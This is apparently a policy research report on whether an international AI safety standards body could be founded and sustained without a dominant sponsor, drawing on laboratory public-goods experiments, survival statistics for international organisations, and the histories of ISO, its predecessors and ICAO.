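A minimum-participation clause states how many members must join before an agreement takes effect. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let groups of six set their own minimum. In each of 20 rounds, players voted on the minimum, and the number with the most votes was adopted. They then decided one by one whether to join, and could see what the others had decided.

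Each of the six players earned 10 if nobody contributed. Each contribution cost the contributor 10 and paid every player 4.5, so each player earned 27 if all six contributed. Groups set the minimum number of members at six in 72 per cent of rounds, and all six players joined in 95 per cent of those rounds. Groups reached an agreement in 85 per cent of all rounds.

This is encouraging for a body with no sponsor, but the software enforced the clause, whereas real governments could drop it if one of them refused.

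In a second version, contributions after the third added nothing, so the group as a whole did best if three players contributed and three did not. Each of the three members would earn 13.5, more than the 10 they would get without an agreement, while each outsider would earn 23.5. Groups reached an agreement in only 47.5 per cent of rounds. They chose a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement failed in 31 of them, usually because a player whose membership was essential refused to join. In 18 of those cases, that player had voted for the minimum of three.

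In 22 other rounds all six players joined, and three of the contributions were wasted. Each player earned 13.5, the same as members of a three-player agreement would have earned. The only difference for members was that there were no outsiders earning more than they did.

AI safety resembles this second version in one respect, since only a few states host frontier developers and only those states can make their models safer. But the outsiders in the game could have contributed and chose not to. Members of an AI body would probably resent a state that hosts a frontier developer and stays out, but they might not resent the absence of a state that has none. McEvoy and colleagues did not test this distinction.

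The experiment also tested mild inequality by paying half the players 5 per contribution and the other half 4. Agreements were slightly less common, but not significantly so. The gap was small and all the players faced the same cost, so the result is weak evidence about a group in which two members bear the entire cost. The experiment also had only 72 players in total, with three groups in each treatment.

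*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports less encouraging results. Its experiment supported the pessimistic theory that coalitions will be small. But groups often came close to the best possible outcome when every player had to take part in negotiating a lowest common denominator. A body without a sponsor would struggle to copy this because it cannot make reluctant states attend.

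### Moving to a group that punishes

In these experiments the software made members pay, but in an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach left enforcement to the players. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated the 2006 experiment exactly, except with 1,008 people instead of 84, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

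Populations of 12 players played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each player chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Players then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to their own group's fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally within that group. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

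In the original experiment, only 37 per cent of players chose the sanctioning group in the first round, but 93 per cent were in it by the last round. By then, its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other group. Members of the sanctioning group earned less than players in the other group before round five (36.7 tokens a round against 42.6) and more afterwards (47.1 against 41.4).

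Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the experiment in seven European countries and met all their criteria for a successful replication in five. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players ended up in the sanctioning group, and in both Oxford and Warsaw that group's members did not earn significantly more in the final round. But at every site the general pattern held, and more players chose sanctions at the start than in the original experiment.

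The experimenters offered the sanctions ready-made, so the players did not have to agree on creating them. More importantly, the sanctioning group's fund was a club good, meaning that anyone who stayed out of the group got nothing from it. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that such a design largely removes the free-rider problem in founding an institution, because nobody can benefit from the institution without joining it.

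The experiment is better evidence about sustaining a club than about founding one. Members were free to leave every round, and most stayed and policed one another. They could also compare the two groups' average earnings before each choice. Developers deciding whether to stay in an AI safety body could not make this comparison, because their accounts would not show the accidents that testing had prevented.

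### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster might persuade states to cooperate even without an institution. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game once in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

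An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought their shares, the tenth could pay €6 to avoid losing €15, and so was better off contributing than free-riding. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, though neither was binding. Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, one player broke a pledge. When the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster.

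Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain. They spun a wheel to set it between 100 and 200 chips, but only after everyone had contributed. Within that range, each additional €1 chip cut every player's chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15. Together with the usual €0.05, the contributor got back €0.20 for €1, while the group got €2 in total, so the players again faced a prisoner's dilemma.

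| **What players knew** | **Average group target proposed** | **Average total contributed** | **Groups that avoided disaster** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets and then contributed about half as much. Between 75 and 82 per cent of them gave less than they had pledged. An AI summit could likewise produce ambitious joint statements but lead to very little testing.

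The danger from AI looks more like the case with an uncertain threshold. Researchers disagree about how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, and no government can observe that threshold in advance. A standards body could declare a threshold of its own, such as the ability to break into power networks unaided. But the known threshold worked in the laboratory because everyone believed that crossing it would cost them €15. A declared threshold would have the same effect only if developers expected a comparable loss from crossing it.

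Reducing the uncertainty may help even if some remains. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide. Their players' behaviour changed sharply around the predicted dividing line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

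Players in these games knew the odds, but nobody knows them for AI. The evidence is mixed on whether unknown odds make cooperation even harder. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some experiments in which groups did worse when they did not know the odds and others that found no significant effect.

### Tying trade to the public good

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against a climate club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) dropped that assumption in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. They showed theoretically that if outsiders can retaliate, linking trade to a public good can at best create a situation in which a country benefits from joining only if enough others join.

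In their experiment, a player who withheld a contribution kept 5 points, and one who contributed gave 2 points to every player, including itself. Contributing therefore left a player 3 points worse off, as in the 20-state example. Groups voted on whether to make free trade conditional on contributing. Under a "unilateral" rule, one vote in favour imposed this condition on everyone. Under a "multilateral" rule, the condition took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

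Groups tried to link the two issues more often under the unilateral rule than under the multilateral rule, but they were less likely to get everyone to cooperate. Overall, players did better under the multilateral rule, especially when trade was worth little compared with the public good.

A club without a leading state therefore seems safer if its penalties take effect only after enough members have signed, although the club may then never start. Trade penalties are material incentives, so this result does not directly help a body that has no such incentives.

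### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied the competition that an AI safety body would have to restrain. Participants played in 172 pairs. Each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

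Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the statistical evidence is weaker for race position than for the rival's last move.

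If real developers behave similarly, reliable news that their competitors are being careful may change their behaviour more than warnings about danger. A standards body could provide that news. However, the players could not form such a body, and the risk they took fell only on themselves. They would have had even less reason to choose Safe if the harm had fallen on outsiders.

### What the experimenters supplied

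None of these experiments had a dominant player, but in all of them the experimenters did part of a sponsor's work. They wrote the rules, counted the votes and, in most cases, made sure members kept their promises. Kosfeld and colleagues ran an extra treatment in which members could break the rules but faced certain punishment. Players took longer to learn, but the results were otherwise similar. That treatment still had perfect monitoring, which an AI safety body would lack.

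The stakes in these experiments were small, and most of the players were alike. Kosfeld's participants earned about €24 for two hours, so refusing an unfair agreement cost them very little. A government might accept an unfair deal if refusing seriously endangered its banks or hospitals, or voters might make it less willing to accept one. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that Australia's environment minister doubted in 2001 that the Kyoto Protocol could succeed without the United States. The remark fits their finding, but he may have been thinking about effectiveness rather than fairness.

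Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against extending their results to places with different cultural traditions. They had planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic forced them to drop all three.

The experiments are also much better suited to studying how institutions are founded than how they are sustained. Kosfeld's players had to form their organisation again every round. Gürerk's players could stay in an institution for 30 rounds, but they were the same people throughout, so none had to honour a predecessor's commitment.

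## Statistics on how long international organisations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed.

An organisation counted only if it had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, regular meetings and a budget. This excludes bodies whose main members are not governments, such as ISO or the body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also excludes organisations created by other organisations, so an AI agency set up by the United Nations would not count. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites earlier research covering 1981 to 1992, which found that these organisations ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate.

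### How many die, and how soon

The 218 organisations counted as dead ended in different ways. Member states formally dissolved 58, and another 48 faded away, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni defines as more than ten years without activity. Another 61 were replaced by successors and 40 merged with other organisations, so some of the work may have continued in nearly half the cases.

Other studies count only the organisations that ended without a merger or successor. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) covers a sample of 150, chosen to represent different regions and policy fields, with a few prominent organisations added. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers almost every organisation on the standard list.

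| **Study** | **Organisations** | **Period** | **Deaths** | **Do mergers and successions count as deaths?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 1815–2015 | 218 (39%) | Yes |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | 1815–2014 | 36 (24%) | No |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | 1909–2014 | 136 (26%) | No |

International organisations are at risk in their early years, though less than the headline figures suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that 22 per cent of the organisations that died did so within ten years of founding. Those 47 organisations were about 8 per cent of the 561 that governments founded. About a fifth of the 561 died within 20 years.

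The international organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure leaves out every organisation that still exists. Debre and Dijkstra account for the surviving organisations and estimate a median lifespan of about 65 years, even with mergers and successions counted as endings.

### Alive, dead or neither

An organisation can survive for decades without doing what its members founded it to do. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such organisations "zombies". She studied 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members and were active at some point between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52 per cent as alive, 38 per cent as zombies and 10 per cent as dead.

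Gray counts an organisation as dead if a standard yearbook did not list it or recorded it as inactive. A zombie still holds meetings, but its members trade less with one another than a statistical model predicts from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. An organisation counts as alive if it is active and its members trade at least as much as the model predicts.

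This test is rough, because members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat could change, and an organisation that fails at its first task may succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade but went on to build a peacekeeping system that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. Even so, if her test is roughly right, counting the organisations that survive would miss most of the failures.

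Survival is weak evidence of commitment, partly because governments can easily keep a small office open and send junior officials to an annual meeting long after they have stopped following the rules. Under the ten-year test for inactivity, an organisation still counts as alive if it has not met for nine years. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012, so the test would have counted it as dead before it revived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts that activity varies greatly, but found that most organisations that are inactive for ten years stay inactive.

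An AI safety body would be harder to assess than a trade organisation because nobody has a model that predicts how many accidents would have happened without it. More useful signs of commitment would be whether members pay their dues on time, have their developers run the agreed tests and accept unfavourable findings. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. A new body has no such record, so it would need to start one in its first year.

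### Why technical organisations last longer

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared types of organisation by their hazard, which is the risk of ending at a given time after surviving until then. Other things being equal, the hazard for technical and scientific organisations was about 40 per cent lower than for economic ones, or about 53 per cent lower when mergers and successions did not count as deaths. Technical organisations that did end were more likely than other types to merge or hand over to a successor.

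The First World War shows the same pattern on a small scale. Only two of the 19 technical organisations that existed in 1914 ended during the war or in the decade after it, compared with half of the other 28 organisations. Across all types, the survivors had an average of 14 members, and those that ended had an average of seven.

This is encouraging for an AI standards body. However, many of the long-lived technical organisations, such as the ITU (founded in 1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874), wrote compatibility standards, which are less prone to free-riding than safety standards.

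Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also attributes the survival of technical organisations to their low political profile. AI safety lacks this protection because governments regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic power. A body that tests whether models can attack computer networks would use technical methods but might be as exposed to political conflict as a security organisation. Security organisations had a hazard of death about 79 per cent higher than economic ones when mergers and successions were not counted as deaths.

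### Staff numbers and survival

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design affects its chances of survival. Their clearest result was that organisations whose secretariats had more than 50 permanent staff had a hazard of death about 90 per cent lower than those with smaller secretariats after 1945, and about 77 per cent lower over the whole period since 1815.

Only four of the large organisations in the sample closed. Major upheavals ended the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and COMECON, the Soviet-led economic bloc. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing quickly and it faced competition from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. An AI standards body would also face rapid change in its field and competition from other organisations.

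Staff may well help an organisation survive. They can find compromises between governments, take on new tasks when old ones become obsolete and look for other sources of money. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more and kept operating.

But governments also give more staff to organisations they already value, so a well-staffed secretariat could be a sign of the commitment that keeps an organisation alive, and hiring more people would not create that commitment. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and do not claim to know which explanation is right.

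Debre and Dijkstra's staff figures raise two further doubts about the link between size and survival. They used the last available figure for each organisation, which may be low because a failing organisation can lose staff before it closes. This probably explains little of the result, because they checked older records and found only two organisations whose staff had declined. Missing records are more of a concern, because exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. When descriptions of an organisation gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they classed it as small. If some of these organisations were large, the link is weaker than it looks.

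The quality of an organisation's staff may also matter more than their number. Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and give them freedom to act, and her statistical tests support this. She gives the example of CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation that put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous. As Guyana became poorer and its capital more violent, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. An AI safety body would have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the companies it was testing, and those companies could pay them far more.

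Treaty clauses that let members withdraw or amend the rules made no detectable difference to survival. This surprised Debre and Dijkstra, because negotiators often include such clauses to help an agreement survive unexpected events. However, about three-quarters of the organisations had these clauses, which left few without them for comparison.

### When a member leaves

Debre and Dijkstra found no significant link between an organisation's survival and how unevenly power was distributed among its members. This is mildly encouraging for a body without a sponsor, because if organisations depended on a dominant state, those with one very powerful member should last longer. However, only 36 organisations in the sample died, too few to rule out a real effect. The measure of power also includes factors such as military spending and steel production, and a state with plenty of both may contribute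 little to a particular organisation.

States announced that they were leaving an international organisation more than 400 times between 1913 and 2022, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The organisation later died after only about 13 per cent of these withdrawals, and the state came back after 40 per cent. On average, a withdrawal did not significantly raise the risk that the organisation would die the following year.

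It mattered more when a founding member left. The organisation's estimated risk of death was then about five times as high, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to nearly 20 times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a departing founder takes away some of the organisation's legitimacy and memory of its purpose. A founder may also leave because it sees that the organisation is failing.

Withdrawals by economically powerful members were associated with survival, but this is weak evidence that they help an organisation survive. The estimate is so extreme that it probably means no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful member left. There were 100 such withdrawals, and the average organisation had only a 0.7 per cent chance of dying in any given year, so fewer than one death would be expected even if the withdrawals made no difference. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest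 that such an exit can lead to reforms, bring the remaining members together or end with the powerful state's return.

"Powerful" is also a loose category here, since it includes any state with one of the three largest economies in the organisation, whether or not it paid much of the budget. Counterexamples include the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization, which collapsed in 2007 after its leading states withdrew.

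The evidence on whether other members follow when one state leaves is mixed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) identified contagion as one of the main reasons states leave, along with growing disagreement with the other members. They found no link between nationalism and withdrawal from 1975 to 2014. Research on the European Union suggests that generous terms for the first country to leave encourage others to follow, whereas a painful exit deters them. Support for European integration rose in other member states after Britain voted to leave.

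It is also unclear how much damage several departures do. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation's risk of death rose when several members left. In the published version, it did not rise significantly. Because the result changed between drafts, it is a poor basis for assuming that a body could safely lose several members.

An organisation may survive but no longer control the behaviour it was meant to restrain. Japan announced its withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission after failing to persuade it to lift its ban on commercial whaling. The commission continued with members who agreed more closely, but its ban no longer applied to Japan. Likewise, if an AI safety body lost a country with frontier developers, its remaining members could agree more while the body protected people less.

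### The United States withdrawals of 2026

A much larger test began on 7 January 2026, when President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them United Nations entities. The list included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber security, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Neither the ITU nor ISO, whose American member is a private organisation, was on the list.

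The main standards bodies therefore kept their American members, and the order provides little evidence of how they would cope without them. It does show that the United States was willing to leave dozens of organisations at once. Anyone designing an AI body that depends on American money would have to plan for the United States leaving.

The number of withdrawals is also a poor measure of the money lost. Many of the UN entities are offices or programmes with no separate membership, and the memorandum defined withdrawal from these as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Treaty organisations often require a year or two's notice, during which a departing member still owes dues, so the full effect on their budgets may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

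Past cases suggest that a well-established organisation can survive the loss of American money, though not without harm. UNESCO went through a budget crisis after the United States stopped contributing in 2011, and its staff led the response. Both UNESCO and the Palestinian refugee agency were large and had many other governments to turn to, whereas a new five-member body that lost American funding would have only four.

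Survival statistics will be slow to show any damage. An organisation that stopped all activity in 2026 but never formally closed would not count as dead until 2036. Unpaid dues, vacant posts and cancelled meetings would show the damage much sooner.

### A small technical body in its first ten years

Eight per cent of intergovernmental organisations died within a decade, which is the starting estimate of the risk for a new one. The data cover only organisations that had already secured at least three governments, a secretariat and a budget. They leave out negotiations that collapsed before that point, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the chances of founding a body in the first place.

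A technical mandate should lower the risk, and a small membership should raise it. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates, having 16 fewer members is enough to cancel the advantage technical organisations have over economic ones. She warns that this membership effect may partly reflect successful organisations attracting more members. Still, the founders of a body of five or ten states should not expect it to be as durable as the ITU, which has near-universal membership.

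An AI standards body's voting rules could also affect how long it lasts. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations that decide by majority vote were more likely to die in their early years than those that require consensus, but less likely to die later. This may be because voting coalitions take time to settle. The finding would favour starting an AI body with consensus, although any member could then block a stricter safety test.

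Among the economic organisations Gray studied, zombies outnumbered dead organisations by nearly four to one. If the same pattern holds for AI safety, a new standards body is more likely to become a zombie than to close. It could reach that state quickly, because its tests would need constant updating as models improved. It could keep meeting and publishing while its standards fell years behind the systems they were meant to cover.

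The International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, a small technical body founded in 1902 to standardise drug names, did not last. Any country could join, but it had only nine members when the First World War broke out. The war restricted travel and reduced its funding, and its work soon stopped. Governments still needed common drug names, and the World Health Organization took on the job after 1948.

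## Histories of standards bodies in engineering, aviation and finance

The drug-name secretariat ran short of members and money when war broke out. A much broader standards body ended in a similar way a generation later, but engineers soon replaced it with ISO. The same four questions apply to ISO and to three other bodies, in aviation, banking and the fight against money laundering: who started it, who paid for it, what members gained, and what kept it going after the founders' interest faded.

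### Why ISO's predecessor failed

In 1906, 33 delegates from 13 countries met in London to found the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which was to standardise the names and ratings of electrical equipment. According to *Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy, 2007), each country had one vote and paid an equal share of the central office's costs. The IEC published a decision as its own only if the vote was unanimous. Otherwise it listed the countries that had voted for and against. Britain's society of electrical engineers did most of the organising, with American help, and housed the central office.

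In 1926, national standards associations used this model to found the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA), which covered industry as a whole. The Americans wanted it to exchange national standards rather than write international ones, and its constitution put off international standards until the ISA had more experience.

The ISA's members also disagreed about units of measurement. Britain and the United States, the main countries that used inches, never took full part, and the ISA had to set up separate committees for inch and millimetre screw threads. One of its few successes was an agreed ratio for converting inches to millimetres. It also settled where the soundtrack goes on cinema film, and its German-run paper committee worked out the A4 sheet.

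The Americans delayed joining the ISA partly because their own standards association was short of money. In 1921 it had asked the Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, for help, but the foundation replied that "the work ought to be carried out by the industries". An appeal to firms for voluntary donations cost nearly as much as it raised. After visiting Europe, the association's secretary reported that standards bodies there were funded by dues from member trade associations and firms. The Americans took years to open their membership that widely, and they joined the ISA only in October 1929, less than two weeks before the stock market crash. World trade then collapsed, which made international standards less important.

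ISO's *Friendship Among Equals* (1997), a collection of memories from people who worked for ISO, describes how small the ISA was. The Swiss engineer Huber-Ruf ran it almost alone, drafting, translating and copying its documents at home in Basel with his family's help. One of the ISA's founders later said it "never fulfilled our expectations". Its president suspended its work during the war, and its members later concluded that it had ceased to exist in 1942.

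The ISA had no dominant sponsor, and no country gained market access by joining. Many of its standards were compatibility standards, which benefit the firms that use them, an advantage that an AI safety body would lack. But that benefit was small while two of the largest industrial economies kept using their own measurements.

### Founding ISO

The Second World War gave countries that used inches a reason to care about international standards. Yates and Murphy cite an estimate from *The Economist* that differences between British and American screw threads alone added at least £25 million to the cost of the war. In 1944, Britain, Canada and the United States set up a temporary standards committee for the Allies, and 18 countries eventually took part. The committee started too late to help the war effort much, but it gave its members an office, working committees and practice in dealing with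 one another. In October 1946, delegates from 25 countries met in London and agreed to replace it with ISO.

The hardest dispute was over whether ISO would write standards or only coordinate national ones. The lead British delegate said Britain would not join any discussion of metric versus imperial units. The founders got round the dispute by having a national standards body administer each technical committee, which, as Yates and Murphy put it, "preserved the fiction that only national bodies established standards". ISO could also start with a very small central staff, because its members supplied much of the administration. It could publish a recommendation as long as no member objected, a looser rule than the IEC's.

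The founders also had to settle how much influence the strongest countries would have. The Soviet Union proposed five permanent seats on ISO's council, as on the United Nations Security Council. It accepted a compromise in which China, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union held seats for the first five years, and then all the seats rotated. The Soviet delegates also wanted Russian to have the same status as English and French, and the others agreed, provided the Soviet standards body did the translating.

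In the same period, the Soviet Union withdrew from the talks on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Yates and Murphy find it surprising that the private-sector leaders who dominated the ISO talks accommodated the Soviet Union more easily than government negotiators did. This is an encouraging precedent for including both the United States and China in an AI body, although neither side in 1946 had much reason to keep its screw-thread specifications secret from the other.

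Under a minimum-participation clause, ISO's constitution would take effect once 15 national bodies had ratified it, and the fifteenth did so in February 1947. Because the threshold was well below the 25 countries involved, no single country could block the founding. Joining was also safe for the first 15, because they could use common standards among themselves whether or not the others joined. By contrast, members of an AI safety body with the same threshold would bear the cost of testing while ten outsiders enjoyed much of the benefit.

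The American standards association nearly asked for a delay. One of its member societies disliked the choice of Geneva, which had beaten Montreal by a single vote, and wanted more time to study the rules. The association's leaders argued that an imperfect organisation was better than none. The association ratified the constitution in November 1946, before any other country, and told the other members it would propose changes later.

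A few committed people also did much of the work, and the most important was probably Charles Le Maistre, a British engineer who had worked for the IEC since 1906. He called the meetings that led to the ISA, ran the wartime committee in his seventies and opened the London conference. He had argued for worldwide cooperation on standards in 1919, and it took him another 27 years and two attempts to get to ISO.

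### How ISO nearly ran out of money

ISO's members had to decide who would pay for it. One delegate at the London conference suggested that each country choose its own contribution. The conference instead adopted a formula based on population and economic strength, and told every delegation what it would owe.

ISO's early membership fees were small. Roger Maréchal, who became its fifth employee in 1949, remembered a minimum of $500 a year and a charge of $6,000 for each of the five largest members, one of which never paid. ISO received less than 500,000 Swiss francs a year. It published two recommendations in its first five years and 57 in its first ten.

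ISO's members raised their dues by 50 per cent in 1957 and by another 30 per cent about a decade later, but the central office still struggled. At a general assembly in New Delhi in 1964, several members criticised the office so strongly that the secretary-general resigned. The post stood empty for eight months, and the next secretary-general lasted about two years. Olle Sturen, the director of the Swedish Standards Institute, took over in September 1968 and found that ISO could not afford his salary. The Swedish institute paid it for the rest of the year while he divided his time between the two organisations.

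ISO had no dominant sponsor to rescue it, but one medium-sized member was willing to pay an official's salary for four months when it was needed. An AI safety body could not count on similar help, because testing frontier models costs far more.

ISO also survived because outsiders began to want its standards. According to ISO, demand for international standards grew in the mid-1960s among multinational companies, government regulators and new standards institutes in developing countries. Its standards for freight containers helped container shipping take off in the same decade. By the mid-1970s, Britain was replacing 74 imperial sizes of screw thread with 13 metric ones. ISO had good reason to present this history as a rescue in its anniversary book, but the output figures support that account. ISO published about 100 recommendations in the 1950s and approved about 1,400 documents in the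 1960s.

Sales of standards now pay for almost half of ISO's work. ISO took in 49.9 million Swiss francs in 2024, according to its *Shaping the future through standards*.

| **Source of ISO's income, 2024** | **Million Swiss francs** | **Share** |
|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | 22.6 | 45% |
| Royalties and sales of standards | 22.0 | 44% |
| Money for specific projects | 5.3 | 11% |

A new AI safety body could not easily raise as much as ISO does from selling standards. ISO offers more than 25,700 standards and related documents and earns an average of about 855 francs a year from each. At that rate, an AI safety body with 50 standards would earn about 43,000 francs a year, which would not pay for one engineer. A few of its standards might sell much better than average, but it would still depend on dues or donations for many years.

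Selling standards also conflicts with letting the public read them. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, notes that most standards bodies depend on membership and licensing revenue, which makes free publication difficult. He suggests that they at least let people read standards of public importance online, including many AI standards. If ISO gave all its standards away, it would have to double its members' dues to make up the loss.

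### Trade rules and trading partners

Governments later gave ISO's standards some legal weight. In 1980, a code under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade called on the governments that signed it to base their technical regulations on international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced that system in 1995, applied a similar rule to all its members.

The WTO rule mainly protects governments that follow international standards. Suppose a country bans a type of electrical plug and a trading partner complains that the ban is really a barrier to imports. If the ban follows an international standard and has a legitimate aim such as safety, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the partner has to show otherwise. This presumption does not apply if the country wrote its own rule instead.

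A country that ignores an international standard can lose a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). European Union law once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru, which exported one of those species, complained to the WTO and won in 2002.

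The WTO rule gives governments a reason to care about what ISO writes, but it can't explain why they founded ISO or sustained it. ISO was 33 years old and past its worst financial crisis when the 1980 code took effect. A new AI standards body might benefit from the rule from its first day, though governments would probably invoke the exceptions for national security.

Trade can also spread a standard without legal pressure. The clearest evidence is ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. ISO launched it in 1996, and facilities in over 150 countries had certificates by the end of 2009, according to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*.

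Prakash and Potoski's *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006) examined 108 countries over seven years to test whether trade weakened or strengthened environmental standards. It found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 when their country's main export markets had already adopted it. A supplier may seek certification because its customers abroad are certified and expect the same of it.

The chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, spread in a similar way. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, which covers 195 countries from 1985 to 2017, finds that national industry associations in developing countries were more likely to join when their country exported chemicals to countries that had already joined. The total volume of a country's chemical trade made no difference. Political scientists call this the "California effect", after carmakers that met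 California's strict emissions rules and then built cleaner cars for other markets too.

Published estimates may exaggerate how much exporting increases a firm's likelihood of getting ISO 14001 certification. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes) reviewed the research on this question and found substantial publication bias, which means that journals were more likely to publish some results than others.

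A certificate is also useful only if it changes what firms do. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations. They treat the certificate as a club good because only members can use its reputation to show that they are careful.

But those facilities already had to comply with government regulations. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014), a later cross-country study, found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depended on how strict each country's regulations were. The American result may therefore not carry over to frontier AI, which many governments hardly regulate.

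Trading partners could partly replace a sponsor for an AI safety body. If banks and hospitals in a few large markets bought only from developers that met its standards, foreign developers would have a reason to meet them too. The body would still depend on a material incentive, though, and someone would have to persuade the first buyers to require the standards.

### Aviation safety and the right to land

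Aviation was politically sensitive long before governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 1919, the American standards association declined to work with an international commission on aircraft standards because it thought Congress would have to decide. Yates and Murphy note that the association did not take this view of any other field it discussed.

Governments therefore founded ICAO themselves. The United States invited its allies and several neutral countries to Chicago in November 1944, and 52 states signed a convention there in December. The convention took effect in April 1947, after 26 states ratified it. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and did not join until 1970. Member governments pay for ICAO, mostly in proportion to their national income and partly according to how much their airlines fly. The United States pays the largest share.

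In return, the convention requires other members to accept the certificates and licences a member issues, as long as these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline that flies to 30 countries would struggle to get every aircraft and pilot approved 30 times. A member may depart from a standard, but it must tell ICAO, which informs the others.

This arrangement depends on each government checking its own airlines properly. For nearly 50 years, no outsider systematically checked whether they did. In 1992, after several accidents involving foreign airlines, the American aviation regulator began to assess whether other governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government fails the assessment, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States. ICAO began its own audits a few years later, at first only of countries that requested them, and made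 them compulsory for all members in 1999.

Thailand's experience shows how the audits and the penalties work together. In 2015, ICAO announced that its auditors had found a serious problem with how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new routes, and the United States downgraded Thailand later that year. Thailand reorganised its aviation regulator and rechecked its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but other governments trusted its finding and decided how to respond.

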